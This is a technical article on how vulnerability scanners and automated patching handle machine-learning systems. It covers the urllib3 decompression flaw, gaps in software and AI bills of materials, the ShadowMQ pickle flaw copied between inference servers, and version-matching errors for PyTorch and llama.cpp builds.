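# Vulnerability scanning and automated patching for machine-learning systems

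## How vulnerability scanning works and what a machine-learning system is made of

Vulnerability scanning, as used here, is the automated search for known security flaws in the components of a piece of software. The scanner compares a list of the components with public databases of reported flaws, so it does not discover new ones. In automated patching, a program then looks for a version of the affected component without the flaw and proposes or installs it. Organisations depend on both because most modern software consists largely of other people's code, and nobody can follow the security news of several hundred libraries by hand.

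A machine-learning system contains many such libraries, and scanners handle them like any others. It also contains a trained model, which ordinary software lacks and which the method's designers did not have in mind. A flaw in an ordinary Python package that involves no model shows how the process should work.

### One flaw, from report to fix

The package is urllib3, a library that fetches data over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Larson, who helps maintain it, writes in *Deprecations via warnings don't work for Python libraries* that it is among the three most downloaded Python packages. Many programmers have it only as a transitive dependency, meaning that they didn't choose it but something else they installed needs it, often the popular requests library.

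A researcher who goes by the name Cycloctane reported a flaw in how urllib3 reads compressed data. A program can use the library to read a large response in small pieces, such as 256 bytes at a time, so that the whole response never sits in memory. But if the response was compressed, urllib3 could unpack far more than the requested piece at once and keep the surplus in memory. A malicious server could therefore send a small file that expands enormously, called a "decompression bomb", and exhaust the resources of the machine that requested it. One maintainer coordinated the response to the report, Larson analysed the flaw and another developer reviewed the fix.

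The flaw then needed a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a public entry that gives one known flaw a unique identifier so that everyone discussing it knows they mean the same one. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue the identifiers, each within a stated scope. A software company, for example, usually covers its own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the CNA with the best-fitting scope the first chance to assign an identifier. Someone who finds no suitable CNA can apply to MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the programme's secretariat. According to MITRE's instructions, a request may be delayed if it lacks details such as the product's name and version.

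For urllib3, the authority was GitHub, which hosts the project's code. According to the copy of the record at GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, GitHub reserved the number CVE-2025-66471 on 2 December 2025 and published the record on 5 December at 16:06 UTC. A record has to name at least one affected product, classify the flaw, describe it in prose and link to a public source. The CVE Program's rules require another public notice of the flaw to appear before the record or at the same time. An authority has 72 hours to publish a record after disclosing the CVE number.

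That other notice was the maintainers' advisory, which Coopersmith (2025) passed on to a security mailing list the same day in *CVE-2025-66418 & CVE-2025-66471 fixed in urllib3 2.6.0*. Much of it is for human readers, such as the remark that the danger arises when a program streams compressed content from untrusted sources. A scanner uses only three details, and all the later automation depends on them being correct: the package (urllib3), the affected versions (1.0 up to but not including 2.6.0) and the patched version (2.6.0).

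The advisory also rates the flaw's severity at 8.9 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a score from answers to a fixed set of questions. According to the answers for this flaw, an attacker can work over the network without an account or help from a user, and can put the system out of service but cannot read or alter data. A second score for the same flaw, 7.5, differs partly because it uses an older version of CVSS (3.1, where GitHub used 4.0) and partly because GitHub also counted a high impact on other systems connected to the vulnerable one. Neither score estimates how likely an attack is.

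The 7.5 severity score came from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST. The NVD copies every CVE record and has traditionally added a severity score and a product list that machines can match. Since April 2026, as NIST (2026) announced, it has added these promptly only for records that meet its priority criteria. In this case, the NVD copied the record within about an hour. It added the score and product name five days later, on 10 December, according to the change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-66471* (2025).

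Scanners do not have to wait for the NVD. GitHub keeps its own advisory database, where the urllib3 entry appeared at 18:15 UTC on the day of publication, according to GCVE's *GHSA-2xpw-w6gg-jr37* (2025). OSV, an open database that Google started, gathers advisories from many sources and stores them in a single machine-readable format. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1998*, the entry for a related flaw fixed in the same urllib3 release, gives a scanner the package's name, the collection it belongs to (PyPI, the public index of Python packages), and the versions that introduced and fixed the flaw.

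CISA, the American agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, reviewed the record the same evening. It noted no exploitation and judged that an attacker could not readily automate an attack. CVE-2025-66471 is not in CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV), a list of flaws that attackers have used in practice. Many organisations patch the flaws on that list first.

Suppliers had to work out which of their products contained urllib3. They can publish the answer as a VEX statement, a machine-readable notice of whether a listed flaw affects a given product. For this one flaw, the copy of the Linux company Red Hat's statement that GCVE held in November 2026 marked 1,975 product entries as fixed, 130 as affected and 4,280 as not affected.

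A scanner needs an inventory of a system's components before it can raise an alert. The standard format is the software bill of materials (SBOM), which NSA (2026) describes as a nested inventory, a "list of ingredients". CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets the current official baseline, and its requirements extend to AI software, according to HSToday's *CISA Updates Software Bill of Materials Guidance to Strengthen Supply Chain Security*. The scanner looks up each listed component in one or more databases to check for recorded flaws.

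A scanner can match a component to a vulnerability record only if both use the same name for it. Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues (2026) describe the two common naming schemes in *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*. A CPE, which the NVD uses for matching, combines a vendor, a product and a version. A package URL identifies a package by the collection that distributes it, as in "pkg:pypi/urllib3", and a program can generate it automatically. Even in this simple case, GitHub's record gives the vendor as "urllib3", while the NVD's CPE gives it as "python". Rosso and colleagues also point out that a scan can only return positive findings. An empty result means that the tool matched nothing, which is no evidence that the product is secure.

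Dependabot, GitHub's scanning and update tool, builds its inventory from the files that declare a project's dependencies. GitHub's *Dependabot security updates* explains that when an alert comes up, Dependabot checks whether it can move the package to a fixed version without disrupting the project's other dependencies. If it can, it picks the lowest version that contains the fix and opens a pull request, a proposed change to the project's files that a maintainer can accept or refuse.

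Ecosyste.ms' *Bump urllib3 from 1.26.19 to 2.6.0* (2025) records one such proposal, which reached the command-line tool of the security company Cycode at 22:07 UTC on 5 December, six hours after the CVE record came out. The advisory listed no fixed release in the 1.26 series, so the lowest fixed version was a major version ahead, and the proposal stayed open until 7 January. The maintainers of pybind11, a library that connects Python to C++, took only until the next day to accept theirs, as Pigweed's *chore(deps): bump urllib3 from 2.5.0 to 2.6.0 in /docs* (2025) shows, but it affected only the tools that build their documentation, where little could go wrong.

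Accepting the proposal only changes a line of text. The fix reaches a computer when a person or a scheduled job rebuilds the environment from the new list, downloads version 2.6.0 and restarts the program. A server that has been running since November still has the old code in memory, even if the project's files have been updated.

### The layers of a machine-learning system

A system that runs a large model is a stack of mostly conventional software. On most servers, the stack sits on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does the many multiplications a model requires. The operating system reaches the GPU through a driver, part of which runs with the highest privileges on the machine. On hardware from NVIDIA, the dominant maker, the next layer is CUDA, the company's platform for running general calculations on its chips. The driver is installed on the host machine, but the CUDA libraries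 are often packaged in the same container image as the application, so different teams may be responsible for updating the driver and the libraries.

Native libraries sit above these and are compiled to machine code, mostly from C and C++. Some multiply matrices or pass data between GPUs. Others decode images, audio and video before they reach the model. Python packages often include copies of such libraries, which makes installation easier but makes an inventory harder to compile.

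The next layer is the framework. PyTorch, the most widely used, lets a programmer describe and train a model in Python while native code does the arithmetic. A finished model then needs an inference server, which is software that loads the model and answers requests with it. vLLM is a Python server built on PyTorch, and data centres use it to serve many users at once. llama.cpp is written in C and C++ and does its own arithmetic without PyTorch, so not every system has every layer. It can run on a laptop with no separate GPU. An inference server that accepts requests from the internet is the part of the stack that strangers can reach most directly.

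Application code is the code the organisation writes itself. It assembles the text sent to the model, looks up documents, checks the answer and passes it to a person or another program. Packages like urllib3 appear in application code, the server and the framework's tools, wherever code fetches files over the web.

The last component is the model file, which holds the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. The server loads these weights and multiplies by them to compute the model's output. A model may have billions of weights, and at two bytes each, seven billion take up about 14 gigabytes. No person wrote them, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them the way a programmer reads source code.

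The file format used to store a model's weights also affects security. For years, PyTorch models were usually saved with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which can include calls to Python functions, so opening a file from a stranger can run the stranger's code. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and a description of their layout.

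### Three assumptions

The method relies on three assumptions about every component it handles. The urllib3 case went mostly smoothly because all three were true or nearly true of it.

**Scanning relies on every component having a name and a version.** PyTorch, vLLM and llama.cpp have both, as do the Python packages around them and NVIDIA's driver and CUDA releases. Native code copied into another package may have no entry of its own in the inventory. The same can happen with Python code. pip, the standard installer for Python packages, carries a private copy of urllib3, and the notices that OpenCVE lists for CVE-2025-66471, a urllib3 vulnerability, include separate Ubuntu notices for pip. In-house application code has whatever version its developers give it, but no public database will list it, because the CVE Program advises against assigning numbers to products that were never publicly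 available. A model file usually has a name, but it may not have a useful version, since people constantly retrain, compress and merge models and publish the results under new names.

**A flaw belongs to a range of versions.** This holds for the same conventional layers, where one release introduces a flaw and a later one fixes it. Even there the data can be incomplete. The version list in OSV's *CVE-2025-66471* (2025), which a program generated from the CVE record, omits the entire 1.26 series, although 1.26.19, the version in Cycode's tool, is well inside the range. The release that ends a range also may not fully fix the problem. According to urllib3's *Changelog*, version 2.6.3 in January 2026 closed a way around the new protection against decompression bombs, and version 2.7.0 in May closed two more. Ranges are much harder to define for weights, because a fault that a model acquired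 in training has no faulty line of code to mark where the range begins or ends.

**A fixed version can replace the old one without harm.** Of the three, this one is in doubt at every layer, including the simplest. Version 2.6.0 of urllib3 repaired the flaw but also removed two old methods for reading response headers. Python had been warning developers about those methods for years. Willison (2025), in a link post on Larson's essay, reported that widely used packages still called them, including the Python client for Kubernetes, a system that manages servers in data centres. The maintainers put the methods back in version 2.6.1, three days after the security release. Anyone whose update bot had installed 2.6.0 at once was rid of a flaw with no known attacks, but their program might no longer run.

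A break of that kind produces an error message, but an update to a machine-learning system's framework or native libraries may leave everything running and slightly change the numerical output. A new driver has to work with both the hardware and the CUDA version above it. New weights make a different model, which may lack abilities the old one had. Where the software helps keep machinery safe, even a good update can invalidate the tests people relied on when they switched the machine on.

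## Listing the components of a machine-learning system

A scanner checks only the components on its list. The contents of that list depend on its source, which is usually the requirements a programmer declared, a lockfile, an installed environment or a container image. For example, a small service that runs a fine-tuned model might have a requirements file with two lines, `torch>=2.4` (PyTorch) and `pillow` (an image-handling library). Each of the four sources would give a different list of the service's components.

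### Four places to look

The requirements file is the easiest to use, because a tool can read it without running anything. But neither line gives an exact version. The first accepts PyTorch 2.4 or later, the second accepts any version of Pillow, and neither lists the packages that PyTorch itself needs. Tools handle this differently. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) tested five SBOM generators and found that two popular ones, Syft and Trivy, list Python packages only if they have an exact version, unless the user changes a setting. For this file they would list neither package. The scanner described in Aveloxis' *Vulnerability Scanning and SBOM Generation* takes the lowest version in the range, here 2.4, and labels the finding accordingly. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) found that GitHub's generator lists such a package without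 a version and leaves out everything that package depends on. Some projects have no dependency file; in one sample of 52 language-model repositories, only 30 had one.

When a package manager such as Poetry has worked out which releases are compatible, it records the exact version of every package it chose, including transitive dependencies, in a lockfile, so other tools don't have to guess the versions. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) studied 2,414 open-source repositories in four languages and concluded that generators produce accurate and consistent SBOMs from lockfiles. However, they took the correct answers from the lockfiles themselves, so the result shows that the tools can read a lockfile, but not that the lockfile matches what is running on a server. An ordinary installation with pip doesn't produce a lockfile, and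 a scanner may ignore most of one that exists. Aveloxis, for example, checks transitive dependencies only if the operator turns that on.

A tool can inspect the environment to find out what is actually installed. The command `pip freeze` lists the names and exact versions of the Python packages present, however they were installed. The list describes one machine on one day, since a fresh installation next month may pick up newer releases. It also includes only the packages pip detects, so it omits Python files that someone copied into a folder and the compiled libraries inside a package.

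A container image packages an application with much of an operating system. A tool such as Syft can read the operating system's package records as well as the Python ones, so it also lists system libraries that pip does not track. A library compiled from source during the image build may have no package record to read. The image also does not contain files added when the container starts, which often include the model file.

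### How often the lists are wrong

Bhuiyan and colleagues measured the errors on a random sample of 200 popular Python repositories. They installed each project's dependencies in a fresh environment, took the output of `pip freeze` as the correct answer, and compared it with the SBOMs from four tools.

| Tool | Listed packages that were installed | Installed packages that it listed | Correct versions among those |
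|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 44.4% | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| GitHub | 33.7% | 57.3% | 21.6% |
| Syft | 13.2% | 34.1% | 31.0% |
| Trivy | 20.3% | 32.3% | 27.4% |

Multiplying the last two columns roughly estimates the share of installed packages that a tool listed with the right version, which is a little under half for Microsoft's tool and about one in eight for GitHub's. The first column may be slightly unfair to the tools, because some of the surplus entries could be real components, such as testing tools, that a plain installation leaves out.

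Many problems with SBOMs come from how projects declare their dependencies. GitHub's SBOMs for the study's Python repositories had 9,575 Python package entries without a version, and for 5,961 of them the requirements file didn't specify one. For JavaScript, where the sample included only projects with a lockfile, GitHub's tool found 87% of the installed packages and gave the right version for 90% of those.

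A missing version produces false alarms as well as gaps. When Bhuiyan and colleagues searched the OSV database for version 77.0.3 of setuptools, a Python packaging tool, it returned two flaws. When they left out the version, it returned six, leaving the user to work out which ones matter.

These were Python projects in general. I expect machine-learning projects would do worse, but the table would not show the main reason, because `pip freeze` also omits the components that cause most of the difficulty.

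### Native libraries, drivers and fetched code

pip installs most packages as wheels, which are archives of ready-built files. To make a wheel run on many versions of Linux, its maintainers often use a program called auditwheel, which copies the compiled libraries that the package needs into the archive. The Pillow wheel contains 16 libraries that arrived this way. According to Larson (2025), in *PEP 770*, a proposal for a Python standard, Syft and the vulnerability scanner Grype detect none of them.

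*Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos et al., 2026) looked for such libraries in the 100,000 most popular Python packages. About 2% of the packages (1,878) contained any, but so many others depend on these that the libraries reach 28% of the packages.

Opening the wheel may not show which flaws it contains. The igraph package, for instance, includes a copy of libxml2, a library for reading structured documents, with 2.9.1 in its file name. The copy came from a Red Hat package whose full version is 2.9.1-6.el7_9.6. Linux distributors backport fixes, meaning they repair an old version without moving to a newer one, so identifying the remaining flaws requires the full version, but the file name gives only the first part.

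Alexopoulos and colleagues built a tool, PyXSieve, to recover the rest. Because auditwheel rewrites a library's descriptive data but leaves its code alone, PyXSieve fingerprints the code and searches for the fingerprint in a database of past Linux packages. If nothing matches, it treats the library as one the maintainers compiled themselves and, where possible, calls the library's version-reporting function. It found the exact origin in 73.4% of cases, and in 94.9% of cases where the library had at least one CVE record.

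A PyXSieve search for a sample of ten known flaws found 39 packages whose latest release contained a vulnerable library and 312 more whose code could reach one. Maintainers have since fixed 54 of the reported cases. The problem is therefore solvable, at least for libraries that come as separate files, but it takes a specialised tool that ordinary scanners don't include.

PyTorch's usual Linux build installs many CUDA libraries as separate NVIDIA packages, which are easy to list because they have names and versions. CUDA libraries are harder to list when other projects copy them into their wheels or compile parts of them into their own code. Generators can't be relied on to detect the compiled-in parts. In tests by Reichmann and colleagues, none of the five generators detected a library built into a C or Rust program, and none detected a Python program's calls to libc, the basic C library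 on Linux. A container gets the NVIDIA driver from its host at start-up, so a scan of the image won't find the driver, and the host needs its own inventory.

Packages installed from a notebook can be missing from the requirements file. A notebook is a document that mixes code with its results, and much model development happens in one. A researcher who needs another package types an install command into the notebook and doesn't update the requirements file. `pip freeze` will find the package if someone runs it before the environment is deleted. Otherwise, a tool can search the code for import statements, which cdxgen, another of the five generators, does with a non-default setting. But an import statement doesn't include the package's version and may not use its name, as with Pillow, which is imported as `PIL`.

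Some components don't exist on the machine until the model loads. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, the publisher of a model with an unusual design can put Python files next to the weights. The Transformers library downloads and runs those files if the user enables the `trust_remote_code` option. An inventory made when the software was built cannot contain them. The code can also change between server restarts unless the user specifies a fixed revision of the repository. Reichmann and colleagues call code that a program loads for itself "sideloaded" and report that generators found it only in their Go and Java tests.

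### Copied code and the ShadowMQ case

Source code that a programmer copies into a project looks like the rest of the project, whereas a compiled library inside a wheel is at least a separate file. Reichmann and colleagues copied a file from a test package into small programs in six languages, and none of the five generators found it in any of the programs.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, shows how this can affect inference servers. The case began in 2024 with Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack passed data between processes with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. It used the library's Python function `recv_pyobj`, which opens each message it receives with pickle, on a network connection that required no authentication. Anyone who could reach the connection could therefore send a pickle that ran their own code on the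 server.

Meta fixed the flaw in October 2024. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives it two severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3. Oligo Security then looked at other inference servers and found nearly identical code. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

| Project | CVE record | State when Oligo Security published |
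|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Fixed October 2024, JSON in place of pickle |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Fixed May 2025, a safe engine became the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Fixed May 2025, the server now authenticates messages |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Fixed June 2025, msgpack (a data-only format) in place of pickle |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
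| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | Still vulnerable |

When the vLLM flaw became public in May 2025, a scanner that checked dependency lists would not have alerted a company running SGLang. The CVE record named vLLM, and SGLang's copy of the vLLM file did not appear in any dependency list. Both servers used the ZeroMQ library, which a scanner could have found on the list, but the flaw was in how they used the library, not in the library itself.

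SGLang's own comment confirms the copying. For TensorRT-LLM, Oligo Security shows only a similar pattern, and two teams could easily have chosen the same convenience function independently. The distinction hardly matters for an inventory, because neither a copied file nor a repeated mistake is a listed component. Oligo Security, which sells a product for detecting such attacks, also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, although an open connection doesn't prove that a server has the flaw.

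### SBOMs inside Python packages

PEP 770, accepted in April 2025, lets package maintainers declare what they have bundled by putting one or more SBOMs in a reserved folder of the wheel, `.dist-info/sboms`. Installers must copy the folder along with the package. The proposal does not require a particular SBOM format. Ecosyste.ms reproduces an example from the Python Software Foundation, an SBOM for the numerical library NumPy. It lists lapack-lite, which the NumPy team bundles by hand, and libgfortran, which auditwheel adds.

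Ideally, build tools generate software bills of materials (SBOMs) automatically. Larson tried this with a modified auditwheel, and Syft and Grype read the resulting SBOMs correctly. Fedora, a Linux distribution, has build macros that add SBOMs to the wheels it ships.

The standard is voluntary, however, and auditwheel can automate only part of the work. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that roughly half of the packages that ship third-party compiled files use auditwheel. The rest copy the files with their own scripts, which their maintainers would have to change. Copied source code is even harder to list, because someone has to remember where it came from and write that down.

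### Bills of materials for models

A library's entry in an SBOM needs little more than a name, a version and an identifier. For a model, people also want to know which base model it came from, which data trained it and what it is unsuitable for, and an AI-BOM has fields for this information. CycloneDX, one of the two main SBOM formats, has a component type for machine-learning models that includes a structured model card, the document in which a publisher describes a model. The other format, SPDX, added an AI profile in version 3, with fields including training settings, energy use and safety risks.

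Governments have begun to ask for this information too, as CISA's 2026 baseline shows, but tools don't always meet official minimums. Bhuiyan and colleagues checked 10,000 GitHub SBOMs against an earlier American baseline of seven data fields, and none passed, because GitHub's tool never includes a component's supplier.

AI-BOMs for public models are even less complete. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated 97,940 of them, one for each Hugging Face model with more than 100 downloads that they could process. They used a tool from the software-security non-profit OWASP that writes CycloneDX files and scores their completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100 and the highest was 68.7. Every entry had a name, a version and a package URL. About 73% listed a licence, 39% a dataset and 17% technical limitations. Almost all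 had something in the description field, but only 211 had a meaningful description.

Some of these gaps probably come from the generator rather than the publishers. Seven model-card fields, including intended use, were empty in every entry, even though many publishers describe intended use. The score also measures only whether a field has content, not whether that content is correct.

Another approach is to record the facts during training, while they are still available. The tool in *AIGen* (2026) takes data from a program that tracks training runs and uses a language model to write the descriptive text. In a trial on eight projects, it filled in 124 fields. Its developers rated 59% of them free of errors and another 32% good, with minor omissions. These results are encouraging for a small trial, but the approach doesn't help with models already in circulation.

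An AI-BOM entry for a fine-tuned model might look like this in CycloneDX. The model is invented, and the identifiers are shortened.

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "example-org/pump-faults-7b",
  "version": "3f9c1e7a...",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-org/pump-faults-7b@3f9c1e7a...",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b1946ac9..."}],
  "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}],
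  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "example-lab/base-7b",
      "version": "a81d40c2..."
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {"task": "text-generation"},
    "considerations": {
      "technicalLimitations": ["Not tested on diesel pumps"]
    }
  }
}
```

A scanner can act on at most four of these fields. The package URL (`purl`) identifies one exact revision of the model's repository, which the scanner can look up in any database that uses the same name. The hash, a fingerprint of the weights file, lets the scanner confirm that the file on the server is the listed one, or check it against a list of known malicious files. If the base model turns out to have a problem, an organisation can use the `ancestors` field to find every model it has derived from that base. A licence checker can use the licence, while the task and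 the limitation are for people to read.

The entry doesn't mention the PyTorch version the model runs on, or any Python files that came with the weights. Those need their own entries, each with an identifier, which both formats let an author omit. A package URL also works only for things that a package collection distributes, so a source file copied from another project cannot have one. Scanners may ignore even a valid entry. When Rosso and colleagues gave seven scanners 16 handmade SBOMs, several failed to look up some components and gave no warning.

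## Matching components to vulnerability records

Once a scanner has an inventory, it looks up each component in a vulnerability database. It converts the component's name to a standard form, fetches the records stored under that name, and checks whether the installed version falls in an affected range. In outline:

```text
name = standard form of the component's name
for each record stored under name:
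    for each affected range in the record:
        if introduced <= installed version < fixed:
            report the flaw
```

Here "introduced" is the first vulnerable version and "fixed" is the first repaired one. For urllib3 2.5.0 and the decompression flaw, the test 1.0 ≤ 2.5.0 < 2.6.0 is true, so the scanner raises an alert. The outline doesn't specify the standard form of a name or how versions are ordered, and databases and scanners handle both in different ways.

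### Matching names

Names are easy to match within a single package collection. PyPI ignores capitalization and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops as the same character, so `Flash_Attn` and `flash-attn` are one package. A scanner that matches by package URL applies those rules and then looks for an exact match. For example, `pkg:pypi/torch` matches the records for PyTorch's PyPI package.

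A CPE is harder to produce because people choose the official names by hand. As Rosso and colleagues explain, a tool that writes CPEs into an SBOM has to convert each vendor and product to the form in NIST's CPE dictionary, and the package name `torch` doesn't show what that form is. Even the publishers of records differ, as they did over urllib3. For llama.cpp, the CPE in OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026) gives the vendor as "ggml", while GitHub gives it as "ggml-org" in the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026). A scanner that requires vendor names to match exactly would treat these as two products.

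CPEs cover more than package URLs do, including hardware and operating systems. They also don't depend on where a copy came from. PyTorch from PyPI and PyTorch from conda, another collection popular with scientists, have different package URLs, so a record that gives only the PyPI name won't match the conda copy.

### PyTorch and Python's version rules

A record might give the affected versions of PyTorch as "below 2.6.0". A GPU build of PyTorch often has a label after a plus sign, such as `+cu124` for CUDA 12.4. Python's version-ordering rules place a version with such a label just after the same version without it, and a development build before the release it leads up to.

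| Installed version | Comes before 2.6.0 in Python's order | Satisfies the requirement `<2.6.0` |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5.1+cu124 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.6.0+cu124 | No | No |
| 2.6.0.dev20241112+cu124 | Yes | No |

In the first two rows, 2.5.1 is vulnerable and 2.6.0 is fixed, whatever CUDA version they use. The development build has two possible answers because Python has a separate rule for requirements, the lines in a requirements file. Under that rule, `<2.6.0` excludes previews of 2.6.0, since someone who asks for an older version presumably doesn't want an early copy of the newer one. A scanner that uses Python's requirement-checking code therefore won't flag the build, but one that only compares version order will.

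Neither answer is reliable. The build dates from 12 November 2024, so it contains the fix only if the developers had made the fix by then. Flagging the build is safer, because a person can then check the date of the fix.

Even the wording of a range can change the result. If no release came between 2.5.1 and 2.6.0, "up to and including 2.5.1" and "below 2.6.0" cover the same releases. But with the first wording, a scanner that only compares sort order would miss 2.5.1+cu124, which sorts just after 2.5.1. The requirement rule ignores the "+cu124" label in this case and gives the correct result.

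### llama.cpp and build names

Python has published versioning rules, but llama.cpp names its builds with a "b" and a number, and a scanner must compare builds by that number. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes a flaw that lets an attacker write outside the intended memory of an optional server component, and lists the affected builds as b11450 up to but not including b12658. Faisal's *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026) reports that the fixed build came out on 24 November, two days before the security company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw.

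A scanner without a rule for these names may compare them as text, one character at a time, as in a dictionary. Here is what happens to the old build b1200 in Python:

```python
"b11450" <= "b1200" < "b12658"   # True  (as text)
11450 <= 1200 < 12658            # False (as numbers)
```

A scanner that compares build numbers as text places b1200 between b11450 and b12658. It sorts b1200 after b11450 because 2 follows 1 in the third character, and before b12658 because 0 precedes 6 in the fourth. The scanner therefore reports a flaw in b1200 that developers introduced more than 10,000 builds later.

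The same mistake affects current builds. CVE-2026-34159, from April, covers every build before b8492. When compared as text, b12658 comes before b8492, so someone who installed b12658 to fix the November flaw would get an alert for a different flaw, which llama.cpp's developers had fixed in the spring.

Other llama.cpp records don't use build numbers. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) gives the range as "commits 55d4206c8 and prior", where a commit is one saved change to the source code. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78148* (2026) names a single commit, bec4772f6, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86317* (2026) has "up to 0.4.0". A scanner can't tell from commit identifiers alone which commit came first, so it also needs the project's history. None of these three notations can be compared with b12658 without a table that connects them.

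### When copies of a record disagree

OSV avoids some of this trouble by listing each affected llama.cpp build, so a scanner only has to check whether a build is on the list. This works if the list is correct, but for CVE-2026-43630, a flaw that leaks memory contents into server logs, whether it is correct depends on which copy of the record the scanner reads.

VulnCheck issued CVE-2026-43630 on 6 August. Early copies of the record, including *CVE-2026-43630* (2026) from INCIBE, the Spanish government's cybersecurity institute, and Red Hat's *Bug 2512355 (CVE-2026-43630)* (2026), list builds b5702 through b7653 as affected. The later description at OSV gives a wider range, from b4882 up to but not including b8487, but the machine-readable CPE range next to it still has the old limits. OSV's own list of affected builds runs from b5702 to b8485, apparently because its program combined the old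 starting point with the commit that fixed the flaw.

| Build | Later description | OSV's list | INCIBE's and Red Hat's copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| b4882 | Affected | Missing | Outside the range |
| b6000 | Affected | Listed | Affected |
| b8001 | Affected | Listed | Outside the range |

A person reading the description would know that b4882 is vulnerable, but a scanner using the list would not report it. The list also contains entries such as gguf-v0.18.0, which appears to be a release of a separate Python package in the same repository.

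### Embedded copies and backported fixes

Programs that contain llama.cpp usually have their own version numbers. For example, llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp, has versions such as 0.3.16. Even if an inventory lists the copy of llama.cpp inside, a scanner cannot compare 0.3.16 with b11450 without data on which build went into that release. A scanner that matches names loosely could also apply the record for versions "up to 0.4.0" to llama-cpp-python 0.3.16 and wrongly report it as a vulnerable release of llama.cpp itself.

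Backported fixes cause false positives because the repaired version still has a number that looks vulnerable. NVIDIA's PyTorch containers have used versions such as 2.6.0a0+ecf3bae40a, where "a0" marks an early preview of 2.6.0 and the rest identifies a commit. Python's version ordering places this before 2.6.0, so a scanner will flag it for any flaw fixed in 2.6.0, even if NVIDIA has already added the fix.

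Linux distributors publish their own vulnerability data. Debian's *CVE-2026-34159* lists the vulnerable and fixed Debian packages. A scanner should use this data, along with Debian's rules for ordering versions, to check anything installed from Debian. Vendors of machine-learning containers would have to publish similar data for a scanner to recognise their fixes.

### Measuring a scanner's accuracy

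Two measures describe these errors: precision, the share of a scanner's alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of real flaws it reports. The stack in this table is invented, and each row covers only one flaw in the component.

| Component (invented stack) | Really affected | Alert | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| urllib3 2.5.0 | Yes | Yes | |
| An outdated Pillow | Yes | Yes | |
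| torch 2.5.1+cu124 | Yes | Yes | |
| llama.cpp b1200 | No | Yes | Build names compared as text |
| libxml2 with a backported fix | No | Yes | Vendor's fix ignored |
| llama-cpp-python containing llama.cpp b12000 | Yes | No | Different name and version |
| A current NumPy | No | No | |

The scanner raised five alerts, three of them correct, so its precision is 3/5, or 60%. Four components were affected and the scanner found three of them, so its recall is 3/4, or 75%. NumPy doesn't count towards either measure.

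Precision is much easier to measure than recall. A team can investigate its alerts and count the false ones, but to calculate recall it would need a complete list of the flaws in its system, which it doesn't have. Researchers measure recall by building test cases whose flaws they already know.

Rosso and colleagues tested seven scanners on 16 SBOMs they had made by hand, and the scanners often disagreed about the same file. When a component had only a CPE, Dependency-Track reported the expected flaw, and snyk-cli warned that it could not check the component. The other five reported nothing and gave no relevant warning. One of these, FOSSA, showed the component on screen, so a user would reasonably have assumed that FOSSA had checked it.

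Versions also caused problems. Grype and dep-scan ignored the version inside a package URL and read only a separate, optional field of the SBOM, so they missed the flaw when that field was empty. When a package URL had no version at all, Bomber, FOSSA and Vulert reported the flaw anyway, while Dependency-Track and snyk-cli did not. Both policies are defensible, but reporting every flaw of an unversioned component raises recall and lowers precision.

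Among the scanners, only Dependency-Track suppressed alerts for flaws that a VEX statement had ruled out, and it needed a manual step to do so.

Dependency-Track gave the expected result in 13 of the 16 tests and Bomber in six. Rosso and colleagues chose awkward cases on purpose and did not set out to rank the products, so these figures do not measure precision or recall. Some developers updated their scanners after hearing about the results. Still, the cases came from published standards and users' bug reports, so ordinary SBOMs can contain them. Rosso and colleagues also cite earlier work by O'Donoghue and others, who found that scanners gave different results for the same SBOM, and that a single scanner could give different results when the SBOM's file format changed.

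### The supply of records

However good a scanner is, it relies on someone to record which products and versions a flaw affects. The NVD traditionally did this for CPEs. NIST says the NVD completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had risen by 263% since 2020 and a backlog had been growing since early 2024. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference in April, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

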